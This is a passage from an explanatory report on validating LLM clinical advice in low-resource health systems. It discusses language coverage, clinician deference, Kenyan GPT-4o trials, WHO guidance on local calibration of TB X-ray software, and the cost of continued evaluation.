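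*Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages* found almost no loss of accuracy over 4,967 cases. But each of the nine languages makes up at least about 1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages and a rough guide to how much training text a language has. The result is encouraging for clinics that work in one of those languages, but it is weak evidence for languages with much less text online, such as Kinyarwanda.

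No health worker in the Rwandan study acted on the answers, so the study could not measure how readily workers defer to them. Rutunda and colleagues warn that human factors, such as workers not following the advice, could prevent good answers from helping patients. Language could also affect how well workers check advice, so a slightly worse answer in Kinyarwanda could lead to a better decision than one in English. A worker who reads English slowly may accept an English answer she only half understands, but notice that the Kinyarwanda version contradicts what she was taught.

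### Tests, referral and differences within a country

The harm from a wrong diagnosis also depends on whether a test catches it before treatment. The Swiss physicians in the heart attack simulation could check a wrong suggestion with an electrocardiogram. The same deference could be fatal in a clinic without the machine. If a test exposed 12 of the 16 harmful switches in the second clinic above before treatment began, four patients would receive the wrong treatment because of the AI, compared with 16 if there were no test. The figure of four assumes that clinicians order the test, which they may not do once they feel sure of the diagnosis.

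Clinics in the same country can differ widely in any of these conditions. Agweyu and colleagues ran their Kenyan randomized trial in private clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu, as ReachMD notes. AI Consult works inside an electronic record, so a rural public clinic that keeps its notes on paper would have to change its working practices to use it. A clinic with one nurse and few tests would also lack the colleagues and laboratory that help Penda's staff catch mistakes, though it might gain more from good advice for the same reasons.

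Two GPT-4o trials involving Kenya had quite different results. Physicians in the three-country trial scored 18 points higher on vignettes, whereas in the trial at Penda there was no significant difference in treatment failure among patients of clinical officers. The results are compatible because the staff, tasks and outcomes all differed. But neither result represents the effect across Kenya, and a health ministry planning for rural clinics would have to make assumptions to use either one.

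Private clinics in Nairobi may in some ways resemble private clinics in Lagos or Karachi more than they resemble a public dispensary in northern Kenya. A study that reports the staff's training, the tests on site, the distance to a hospital and the AI's local error rate would let readers judge how similar its setting is to another, which they can't do from a label such as "LMIC".

### What WHO guidance asks of local validation

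Local validation means testing an AI system on a health service's own patients, in the conditions where the service plans to use it. WHO's guidance is most specific about software that reads chest X-rays for TB. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that WHO could not combine accuracy figures across products and evaluations because of methodological problems, so it published ranges instead. A programme can't use these ranges to work out how many cases it will miss.

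*Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*, a toolkit from a WHO research programme on tropical diseases, helps programmes set the threshold using local data. The Stop TB Partnership, an international group that supports TB programmes, lists a full study with this toolkit as the most comprehensive of four strategies. The others are to set a threshold and leave it, adjust it when problems appear, or recalibrate it repeatedly as data come in. Carnimeo and colleagues describe adjustments in Manila that resemble repeated recalibration. The Partnership warns in its training material that a product may perform differently in older people or people with HIV, so a single national threshold could still work poorly for some groups.

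LLMs have no single threshold to adjust, because they can be wrong about any disease. WHO's separate guidance on general-purpose models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, warns that a model asked how to treat a disease in a low-income country might repeat an approach that suits only a rich one, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Local validation would need to check that the advice is medically correct and that the clinic has the drugs, tests and referral routes to follow it.

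A technical report from ITU (2023), the United Nations telecommunications agency, which worked with WHO on health AI, recommends that developers test a system on data from outside the development set and compare it with the usual standard of care. The report then calls for a clinical study with a relevant comparison group and a meaningful outcome, followed by continued evaluation once the system is in use.

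*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the first kind, carried out in Kenya. The researchers compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases, and physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and suitability to the context. A test like this can show whether an LLM gives good advice about Kenyan patients, but not whether clinical officers would notice bad advice, because no clinician uses the LLM's answers to make a decision. Researchers would have to measure that in the clinical study.

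Continued evaluation could be expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid experts $9.17 for each assessment. They calculate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year. They recommend developing automated checks.

A random sample would be much cheaper. At the full price, 1,000 assessments would cost about $9,200. If 5% of the LLM's answers were harmful, that sample would estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. To measure deference as well, the programme could ask health workers to record their own decision before and after seeing each sampled answer.
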